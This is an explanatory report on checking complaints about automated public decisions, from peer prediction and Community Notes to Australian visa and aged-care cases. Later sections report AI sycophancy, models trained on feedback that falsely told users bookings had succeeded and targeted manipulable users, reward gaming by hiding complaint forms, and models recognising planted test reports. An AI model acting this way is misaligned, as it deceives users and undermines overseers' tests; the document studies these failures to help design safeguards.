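The likelihood ratio is 4. Since 29 per cent of reports are right, the odds of an error start at 20:49. Multiplying by 4 raises them to 80:49, a probability of 62 per cent. A majority vote would have upheld the decision.

The agency can discover that Ana is better without investigating anything. She agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while Ben and Cleo agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If all three do better than guessing, and each is equally good at recognising right and wrong decisions, then

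Ana's accuracy = (1 + √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04)) / 2 = 90%

This fails if Cleo copies Ben. They then agree every time, so the 0.04 becomes 1, and the same formula puts Ana's accuracy at 58 per cent and theirs at 100 per cent. A coordinated group can exploit this by giving identical answers, and two language models with similar training might give identical answers by accident.

The method is safer when some cases have known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled videos for testing AI models, treated the answers for a trusted subset as known and used them to set each labeller's initial error rates. A benefits agency could use its randomly investigated reports in the same way.

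The basic method also ignores how hard each case is, so an organisation that takes on difficult cases may look careless. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)). Someone with an ability of 2 would be right 88 per cent of the time on cases with an easiness of 1, but only 60 per cent on cases with an easiness of 0.2.

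### Agreement across divides

On the social network X, formerly Twitter, users can write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The programme, now called Community Notes, looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful, an approach known as bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its model:

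predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general mean, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, can each be positive or negative. The software infers them from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, their product is positive and explains some of the rater's approval. Only i_n counts as helpfulness. X's main rule requires i_n to be at least 0.40 and f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

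To see the effect, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0) and their viewpoints are +1 or −1.

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Helpful ratings overall | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 people, all of whom find it helpful | 20 people, none of whom does | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 50 people, 40 of whom find it helpful | 50 people, 40 of whom find it helpful | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |

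For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the other. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike, but X would publish only note B.

The table leaves out a penalty that keeps the estimates small when there are few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that pull i_n towards zero. With k real ratings, note B's score is 0.6 × k / (k + 9), so the note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

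### Accuracy, speed and manipulation on X

Published notes seem to be accurate and effective. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a large majority of raters, the reduction was 22 per cent. But Twitter used that survey to pick the winning algorithm, and picking a winner this way tends to overstate its effect. In a later survey of the chosen algorithm, the reduction was 26 per cent.

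Most notes never appear, or appear late. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published 8.3 per cent of notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte studied from November 2025 to August 2026, X published 10.7 per cent. Laprevotte also found 178,783 unpublished notes that had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older ones, 44 per cent received no more usable ratings after their first day.

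Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings to test how well it resists manipulation. Even with honest raters, the algorithm usually left more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished. When about 20 per cent of raters marked down every helpful note with a particular viewpoint, none of those notes were published, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised and strongly preferred to rate one side's notes, as few as 5 per cent of raters could suppress nearly all the notes they targeted.

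Community Notes also keeps track records, but it measures them against the algorithm's own results. The software ignores anyone whose ratings match those results less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter removed bad raters while they were rare. Once about 12 per cent of raters were marking down helpful notes of every kind, those raters changed the results and passed the filter.

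X has more than a million raters, so a conspiracy of 12 per cent would need more than 120,000 of them. But a small group can concentrate on a single note, which may need only a few dozen ratings. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0 per cent of their targets published. Accounts can also rate earlier notes as if they held opposing views, then agree on the note they want to promote.

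*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving better raters more influence. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish a note once the evidence from its raters is stronger than it was for five notes that X has already published. On past data, this would have published 39 per cent more notes, and the notes that both rules published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Randomly chosen raters rated the additional notes favourably 86 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for X's own choices. The change would cut one account's success rate at suppressing notes to 5.6 per cent but raise five accounts' success rate at promoting them to 17.7 per cent.

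### Harms that only a minority sees

Suppose the benefits agency asked claimants to rate the statement "The software miscounts wages from two part-time jobs". The 500 people with two jobs might find it helpful, while most of the others, who have never seen the problem, might not. If having two jobs matched the viewpoints the software had inferred, the statement would get the same scores as note A, and the agency would treat a real fault as one side's opinion. If having two jobs did not match those viewpoints, the few favourable ratings would barely raise the average. Many people would probably not rate the statement, so it would have too few ratings.

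A majority can recognise a minority's problem if someone publishes evidence that is easy to follow, such as a worked example of the miscalculation. But agreement shows only that a claim persuades different kinds of people. An agency could use bridging to choose the clearest public explanation of a confirmed fault, or to learn which general problems annoy everyone. It should not require broad agreement before it investigates.

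### Peer prediction

Another approach is to reward people for answers that help predict what others will say. Paying people simply to agree would not work, because someone with an unusual experience would do better to hide it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this problem with a method called peer prediction.

Suppose, to adapt their numerical example, that an agency's telephone line is either good, in which case 85 per cent of callers get through, or bad, in which case 45 per cent do. Both are equally likely, and everyone knows these figures. Alice fails to get through. By Bayes' rule, the chance that another caller got through falls from 65 per cent to 54. If the agency paid her for matching the other caller's answer, she would still do better to say "I got through".

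Peer prediction instead turns her answer into a forecast of the other caller's answer and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. One suitable score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other caller's actual answer.

| Alice's answer | Forecast that the other caller got through | Score if the other says "got through" | Score if the other says "failed" | Alice's average score |
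|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I failed" (true) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "I got through" (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Alice earns more by telling the truth, and the agency can add a constant to the payments so that nobody loses money. She doesn't have to do the calculations, but she has to trust the agency to do them properly. If everyone else is honest, honesty is her best choice, so truth-telling is an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

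Callers are also in equilibrium if they all agree to say "I got through". Each then scores −0.34, which is higher than if all were honest, and anyone who answers differently drops to −0.62. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) proves that truth-telling in peer prediction withstands collusion only by groups up to a certain size.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the agency to know the 85 and 45 per cent in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

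information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40 per cent of callers say they failed to get through, but everyone predicted that 25 per cent would say so. Those who said "failed" score ln(40/25) = 0.47, while the rest score ln(60/75) = −0.22. Everyone also earns points for accurate predictions.

Honest answers can score higher because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who failed to get through expects more failures than other callers do, and so expects "failed" to be surprisingly common. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a truthful person's score as the average amount by which their answer shifts another person's beliefs.

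The original method needs a large group. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes a version by Witkowski and Parkes that can work with three people, according to Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). This version takes a second person's prediction, raises it if you answer "yes" or lowers it if you answer "no", and pays you based on how well the new figure predicts a third person's answer. If the second person predicted 30 per cent, "yes" pays better whenever you think the true figure is above 30 per cent.

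Collusion remains a problem here too. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of methods that don't rely on knowing the odds in advance, honesty can never earn reporters strictly more than certain schemes in which they all swap the answers, such as saying "yes" for "no".

### What experiments found

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports a 2014 experiment in which small groups of online workers played an imaginary Halloween game for 20 or 30 rounds. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and told a clown which it was. Under the first peer prediction rule, players earned an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest, but $1.50 if everyone claimed to have M&M's. By the end, players had settled on claiming M&M's in about 46 per cent of the games and on honesty in no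 more than about 5 per cent. Two other rules made that kind of collusion unstable or unprofitable, but no group under those rules settled on honesty. Two-thirds of the people who played alone for a flat $0.90 a round told the truth throughout.

The experiment made collusion easier because players met the same partners repeatedly and saw a summary of their answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that telling the truth took little effort, and that nobody had told the players that honesty could pay. Rewards may work better where honest answers take more effort, but the result is still a good reason to test flat payment first.

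Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet. Most studies of the Bayesian truth serum told people that truthful answers would earn more, without explaining the scoring. In one of these, people said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but only 47 per cent when told that truthful answers would earn more. A group that donated real money gave 44 per cent. The assurance changed people's answers, but the scoring formula may have had no effect. Lehmann also warns that the assurance may be false, since honesty earns the most only if others are honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

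Peer betting, a simpler method, has more direct support. Respondents received a full explanation of the payments, and in one study they admitted to 10 per cent more breaches of infectious disease guidance, though they also said they understood the task less well. In another study, a very similar method had no effect on truthfulness.

### When rewards suit reports of harm

These methods suit events that many people experience separately, such as a broken telephone line or an office that turns people away, but not a private injury. If the software counted wages that one claimant never earned, other people's answers may be unrelated to her case. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that peer prediction can't reward honesty when a person's information is independent of the information used to score it. If the error came from a rule also applied to other claimants, some answers will be related to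 hers, but possibly only those from a small group that the agency has not yet identified.

A claimant also has much more at stake than a survey bonus. If €350 a month depends on her answer, an extra euro for honesty will not change it. If the agency pays reporters at all, it should reward accuracy directly where it can check the facts. Lehmann notes that this works even when each report has only a chance of being checked, so the agency could pay the reporters in its random sample whose statements prove correct.

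### Choosing a method

The typical report to the benefits agency comes from someone with no track record and describes a private event that the agency can check. None of these methods can replace an investigation for that kind of report.

| Reporter | Event | Can the agency check the facts? | Most suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Shared | Yes | Use track records to choose which reports to check first, then apply the finding to everyone affected |
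| Repeated | Shared | No | Use Dawid–Skene if the reporters judge the same events independently |
| Repeated | Private | Yes | Use track records for priority, and still check each case |
| Repeated | Private | No | Treat the record on checkable reports as weak evidence |
| Single | Shared | Yes | Check the event once, whoever reported it |
| Single | Shared | No | Compare independent accounts, and perhaps test peer prediction or the truth serum in a survey |
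| Single | Private | Yes | Investigate the case |
| Single | Private | No | Record it as unresolved, and use a garbled survey to estimate how common the problem is |

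## Deciding what a report may change and who controls the channel

An agency seldom has to be certain that a report is right before acting on it. The evidence it needs should depend on how much harm the response could do and how hard it would be to undo. The agency can acknowledge a letter without risk, but switching off its software would delay payments to every claimant.

### Six possible responses

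| Response | Cost if the report is wrong | Can the agency undo it? | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Almost nothing | Nothing to undo | Always |
| Pause the decision for one person | Some weeks of payments that weren't due | Partly, by recovering the money | When the chance of error passes a threshold |
| Correct the decision | Payments that weren't due, until someone notices | Yes, but the claimant may have spent the money | When an investigator finds an error, or the agency can't meet its burden of proof |
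| Search for similar cases | Staff time | Nothing to undo | When a report points to a particular rule or source of data |
| Suspend the system or one of its rules | Delays for everyone it covers | Yes, but a backlog remains | When a fault is confirmed and staff can't quickly separate the affected cases |
| Compensate | Public money | Hardly ever | When the error caused a loss that a corrected payment doesn't repair |

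The agency can take these steps out of order. For instance, it may start searching for similar cases while the first claimant's case is still open.

Even responses that take little effort can go wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. He had won a tribunal appeal against the refusal of a protection visa, so the Department of Home Affairs had to reconsider his application. Another division of the tribunal then noted that it had no jurisdiction over him, because the appeal had already sent his case back to the department. The department's records included this finding but not the reason for it. In October 2023 its software cancelled his temporary visa as though he had never made a valid appeal.

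Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told him to apply for a new visa, then wrongly rejected two applications. When he complained, it replied that it could not review a decision once made, and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter. His employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months. A third application succeeded, but the department neither apologised nor told him about its compensation scheme until the Ombudsman intervened. It then accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

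Restoring the visa while someone read the tribunal's decision would have cost the department very little.

### A threshold for pausing

Suppose the benefits agency's software cuts a claimant's payment and she reports an error. Pausing the decision means paying the old amount until someone has checked it. If the cut was wrong and the agency lets it continue, she misses rent and borrows money, a harm the agency values at €900. If the cut was right and the agency pauses it, the agency loses €300 in paperwork and payments it can't recover. With p as the chance that the cut was wrong, the average costs are

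- p × 900 for continuing
- (1 − p) × 300 for pausing

Pausing is cheaper when p × 900 is greater than (1 − p) × 300, which rearranges to

p > 300 / (300 + 900) = 25%

At the agency's original reporting rates, a report has a 29 per cent chance of being right, so a report alone is enough to justify a pause. The chance is too low for that in the two floods of AI-written reports, where it is 9 or 23 per cent.

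| | Chance that a report is right | Total cost of pausing nothing | Total cost of pausing every reported decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 29% | €360,000 | €294,000 |
| More mistaken reports | 9% | €360,000 | €1,176,000 |
| More mistaken and more true reports | 23% | €1,080,000 | €1,176,000 |

The figures in the last row are so close that a slightly different guess about either kind of harm would reverse the answer. The agency can also do better than treating every report alike. Even during a flood of reports, it should pause a decision if a payslip contradicts the income the software used.

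Irreversible harm lowers the threshold. If the claimant will lose her flat on Friday, wrongly continuing the cut might cost €9,000, and the threshold falls to 300 / 9,300, or about 3 per cent. The agency should then pause the cut based on her report in all three situations. The threshold is higher when pausing a decision could do more harm than continuing it. If software has suspended a childminder's licence because children may be at risk, wrongly lifting the suspension might cost €9,000 and wrongly keeping it €900, so the threshold is 9,000 / 9,900, or 91 per cent.

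The weakness of this method is that officials set the value of each cost, but claimants bear the larger one. An agency that valued a missed rent payment at €100 would have a threshold of 75 per cent and pause almost nothing. Agencies should publish their figures so that welfare organisations can dispute them.

Automatic pauses also give everyone whose payment falls a reason to report an error, which would lower the chance that any one report is right. The agency can limit this by pausing only when a report makes a specific, checkable statement, except where the harm is urgent, and by investigating paused cases promptly. The pause should last until the investigation ends, since a fixed expiry date would let the agency end the pause by delaying the investigation.

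### Suspending a system

The same arithmetic can help the agency decide whether to suspend a rule. The rule for people with two part-time jobs gets 50 of 500 decisions wrong, or 10 per cent, so pausing all 500 would do more harm than it prevented. The agency should recalculate the 500 by hand instead. If it could not do that for a year, the harm from continuing would grow, and suspending the rule might become the better choice.

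This calculation does not excuse continuing to apply a rule the agency knows is unlawful. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that Australian agencies wrongly cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 jobseekers because neither their procedures nor their software reflected a change in the law. The employment department learned of the problem in September 2023 but did not pause cancellations until July 2024, according to Shepparton News. Even then, another 45 people automatically lost their payments.

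Those 45 cases are a reason to test whether a suspension has taken effect. After switching off a rule, staff can run an invented claimant through the system to see whether it still issues a cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a statement on the same matter, calls for continuing tests of whether automated decisions follow the law.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

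Since November 2025, Australia has used software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much government-funded care older people receive at home. An assessor visits or telephones the person, then enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances. Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that an algorithm assigns a funding level, which the assessor can't change. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category.

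The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, show that the funding algorithm's result depends on what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and whether other factors complicate their care. According to the papers, assessors cannot override this result because the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each funding level, and the department reads them as leaving no room for a different result. Assessors may still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care.

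Scarr (2026) objected in *Senate Speech* that the relevant rule doesn't mention overrides. But a rule that fixes the criteria can exclude other results without mentioning them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Restoring that power therefore probably requires new legislation.

The Ombudsman published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not learn how answers led to results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations and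 published algorithms, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

He said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal department email that it was not one, because independent experts could examine it. In the same email, the official acknowledged that the published rules left out the equations for complicating factors. Experts may well be able to check such equations, but only if the department discloses them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result.

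### How often the tool is wrong

Nobody has published a good estimate of the tool's error rate. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. In its defence, the department cited 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

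The department's own papers support his caution. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the 2023 data, mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system running alongside human funding decisions. It said whether the software could replace the human was outside its scope, and that it was prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding.

Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. The department had finalised 606 by early June 2026.

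| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on (132 of 224). As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, this is not the error rate for all decisions. Ageing Australia, an industry body, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The department could learn how common such mistakes are by having clinicians independently reassess a few hundred randomly chosen people.

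### Should assessors be able to override it?

The department's main argument against overrides is that people with similar needs should receive the same funding. Assessors who can change results may disagree with one another, and they may favour applicants they like, or those with persistent relatives, over people who have nobody to argue for them. Because funding is limited, a higher level for one person can leave less for someone else. A bill to restore overrides covers cases in which the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority, so overrides would tend to raise spending.

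But a consistent tool can make the same mistake about everyone with an unusual condition. In June 2026 the government created a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that can progress quickly, after the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Delay harms these patients irreversibly, and waits were already long. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office, puts the average wait for an assessment outside hospital at 53.5 days in October 2025.

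A more technical objection, made in an Aged Care Insite article, is that the tool combines 11 clinical questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound. They might also partly cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that no studies have measured how well the tool's results predict the services people go on to need.

Barring overrides may not even remove the assessor's discretion. HelloCare (2026) quotes an online forum post in which an assessor described manipulating the tool's inputs to get better results for clients. One post can't show how common this is, but the incentive is obvious. Manipulating inputs is worse than an open override because nobody has to record a reason, and the false answers enter the data that the department plans to use to refine the algorithm.

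Overrides reduce errors only if more of them are right than wrong. Suppose the tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and assessors change 120 results. If 70 changes fix an error and 50 create one, errors fall to 80. If those numbers are reversed, errors rise to 120. A sensible rule would let assessors override the tool if they give a written reason and a colleague agrees, and would have someone check a random sample of both changed and unchanged results. The department could then compare offices for signs of favouritism. Permission alone may achieve little, since Spanish police officers could raise VioGén's risk scores but left them unchanged 95 per cent of the time. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) points out that overrides also don't repair the faulty scoring that made them necessary.

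The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision if the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Liao describes an escalation route that lets assessors revise the information they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year. The Senate passed the override bill, but it stalled when the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite. In November a Senate committee again called for the law to change, Yesil reports.

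### When a system handles complaints about itself

The department that cancelled Mr D's visa also judged his complaints about the cancellation. An operator that judges complaints about its own decisions has several reasons to reject them, since accepting one costs money, creates work and may reveal many similar errors. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to object, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made strategic concessions. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so the study can't show how often ordinary complaints meet the same resistance.

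Software that automates the complaints office may also be optimised for a number that is easy to improve without helping anyone. Suppose the benefits agency, which receives 1,380 reports a year, rewards a manager or an AI agent for reducing that number. Eliminating every error would reduce it to 1,000, because 1 per cent of claimants would report an error even if every decision were right. Hiding the form, if that made everyone half as likely to report, would reduce it to 690 and so earn a bigger reward.

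Targets for closing complaints quickly have a similar flaw, since the quickest way to close a complaint is to skip the investigation. The agency needs these counts to plan staffing, but it should judge its software by the error rate in random re-checks, which hiding the complaint form would not improve.

User satisfaction is an appealing but risky alternative target. OpenAI relied on it too heavily before releasing the flattering version of ChatGPT that it withdrew in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The usual tests looked good, and people who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's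 launch checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the version because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Research published before that release had shown how training on approval can go wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one simulation, models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, models learned to identify them and treated the rest normally. Safety measures during training sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the study used fairly small models and no real customers, it shows that these problems can happen but not how often they happen in current products.

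Later experiments suggest that ratings from real people have the same bias. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that participants rated flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. Those answers also made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

If claimants rated the benefits agency's chatbot when it closed a complaint, the chatbot could learn to reassure them that it had checked everything, whether or not it had. The agency should instead train and assess the chatbot on what investigators later find. It should also check separately how the chatbot treats people who are easily discouraged, since an average could hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

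### Faults that never reach the developers

An honest complaints office can still fail to pass complaints on to the people who maintain the software. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of gap between an algorithm and the organisation around it by studying an unnamed Dutch city's public register of algorithms. They focused on Avola, a program that an outside contractor developed to help caseworkers judge whether people qualify for welfare. The register lists the data and laws that Avola uses, the caseworker's role and the procedure for complaints.

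Eight people from the city's staff, municipal ombudsman offices and civil society organisations helped the researchers map how the system worked and who controlled it. The researchers then applied a method from industrial safety that treats accidents as failures of control. Whoever controls a process needs information about its results. With the participants' help, the researchers identified possible hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful refusals, deteriorating performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. A discussion among eight people about one program can't measure how often these hazards occur.

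A complaints procedure can meet a register's requirements without giving developers the feedback they need. If a caseworker corrects one person's benefit and closes the file, the contractor may never learn that it encoded a rule wrongly, and the next person with the same circumstances will get the same wrong advice. The benefits agency could prevent this by sending every confirmed software fault to the official who commissions changes and requiring a written reply that names the change or explains why none was made. The complaint would stay open until an investigator had run the original case through the new version.

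### Safeguards and how to test them

| Safeguard | How to test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One office receives reports, and another office must approve their closure | Compare the number received with the number closed, open or merged | Both offices answer to the manager whose software is under complaint |
| An outside body can read the original reports | Have it draw its own random sample and compare the reports with the agency's summaries | The agency supplies only summaries, or chooses the sample |
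| Outsiders send in planted reports with known answers | Count how many reach an investigator and get the right result | Staff or software recognise the planted reports |
| The agency publishes outcomes | Have an auditor reproduce the totals from the case files | Vague categories hide withdrawals and unresolved cases |
| A person with power to change the result hears appeals | Include appeals that deserve to succeed among the planted cases | The person lacks the time, the evidence or the legal authority |

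Planted reports are the most direct test, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. An outside body could invent claimants, give some of them a wrong decision and submit their complaints in ordinary language. If the channel loses 10 per cent of reports, 20 planted reports have an 88 per cent chance of exposing at least one loss (1 − 0.9^20). Measuring the failure rate takes many more reports, because if the agency wrongly closed eight of the 20, its true rate of wrongful closure could easily be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent.

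Some planted reports should be complaints about correct decisions, because otherwise an agency could pass the test by accepting every complaint. The planted reports should vary in language, length and persistence, and arrive by post and telephone as well as online. The outside body should keep the list of planted reports secret until the agency has closed the cases, and the agency should block any payments to the invented claimants. If a language model handles the complaints, the planted reports need realistic histories, because a model may recognise an obviously artificial one and treat it more carefully.

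Outside access to reports creates a privacy risk, since a detailed account can identify its author even without a name. The outside body should have a duty of confidentiality, and people should be able to send a warning to that body alone. It also needs a budget and a leader that the agency can't remove. Otherwise the agency could formally keep all five safeguards but make them ineffective by letting the body's funding run out.
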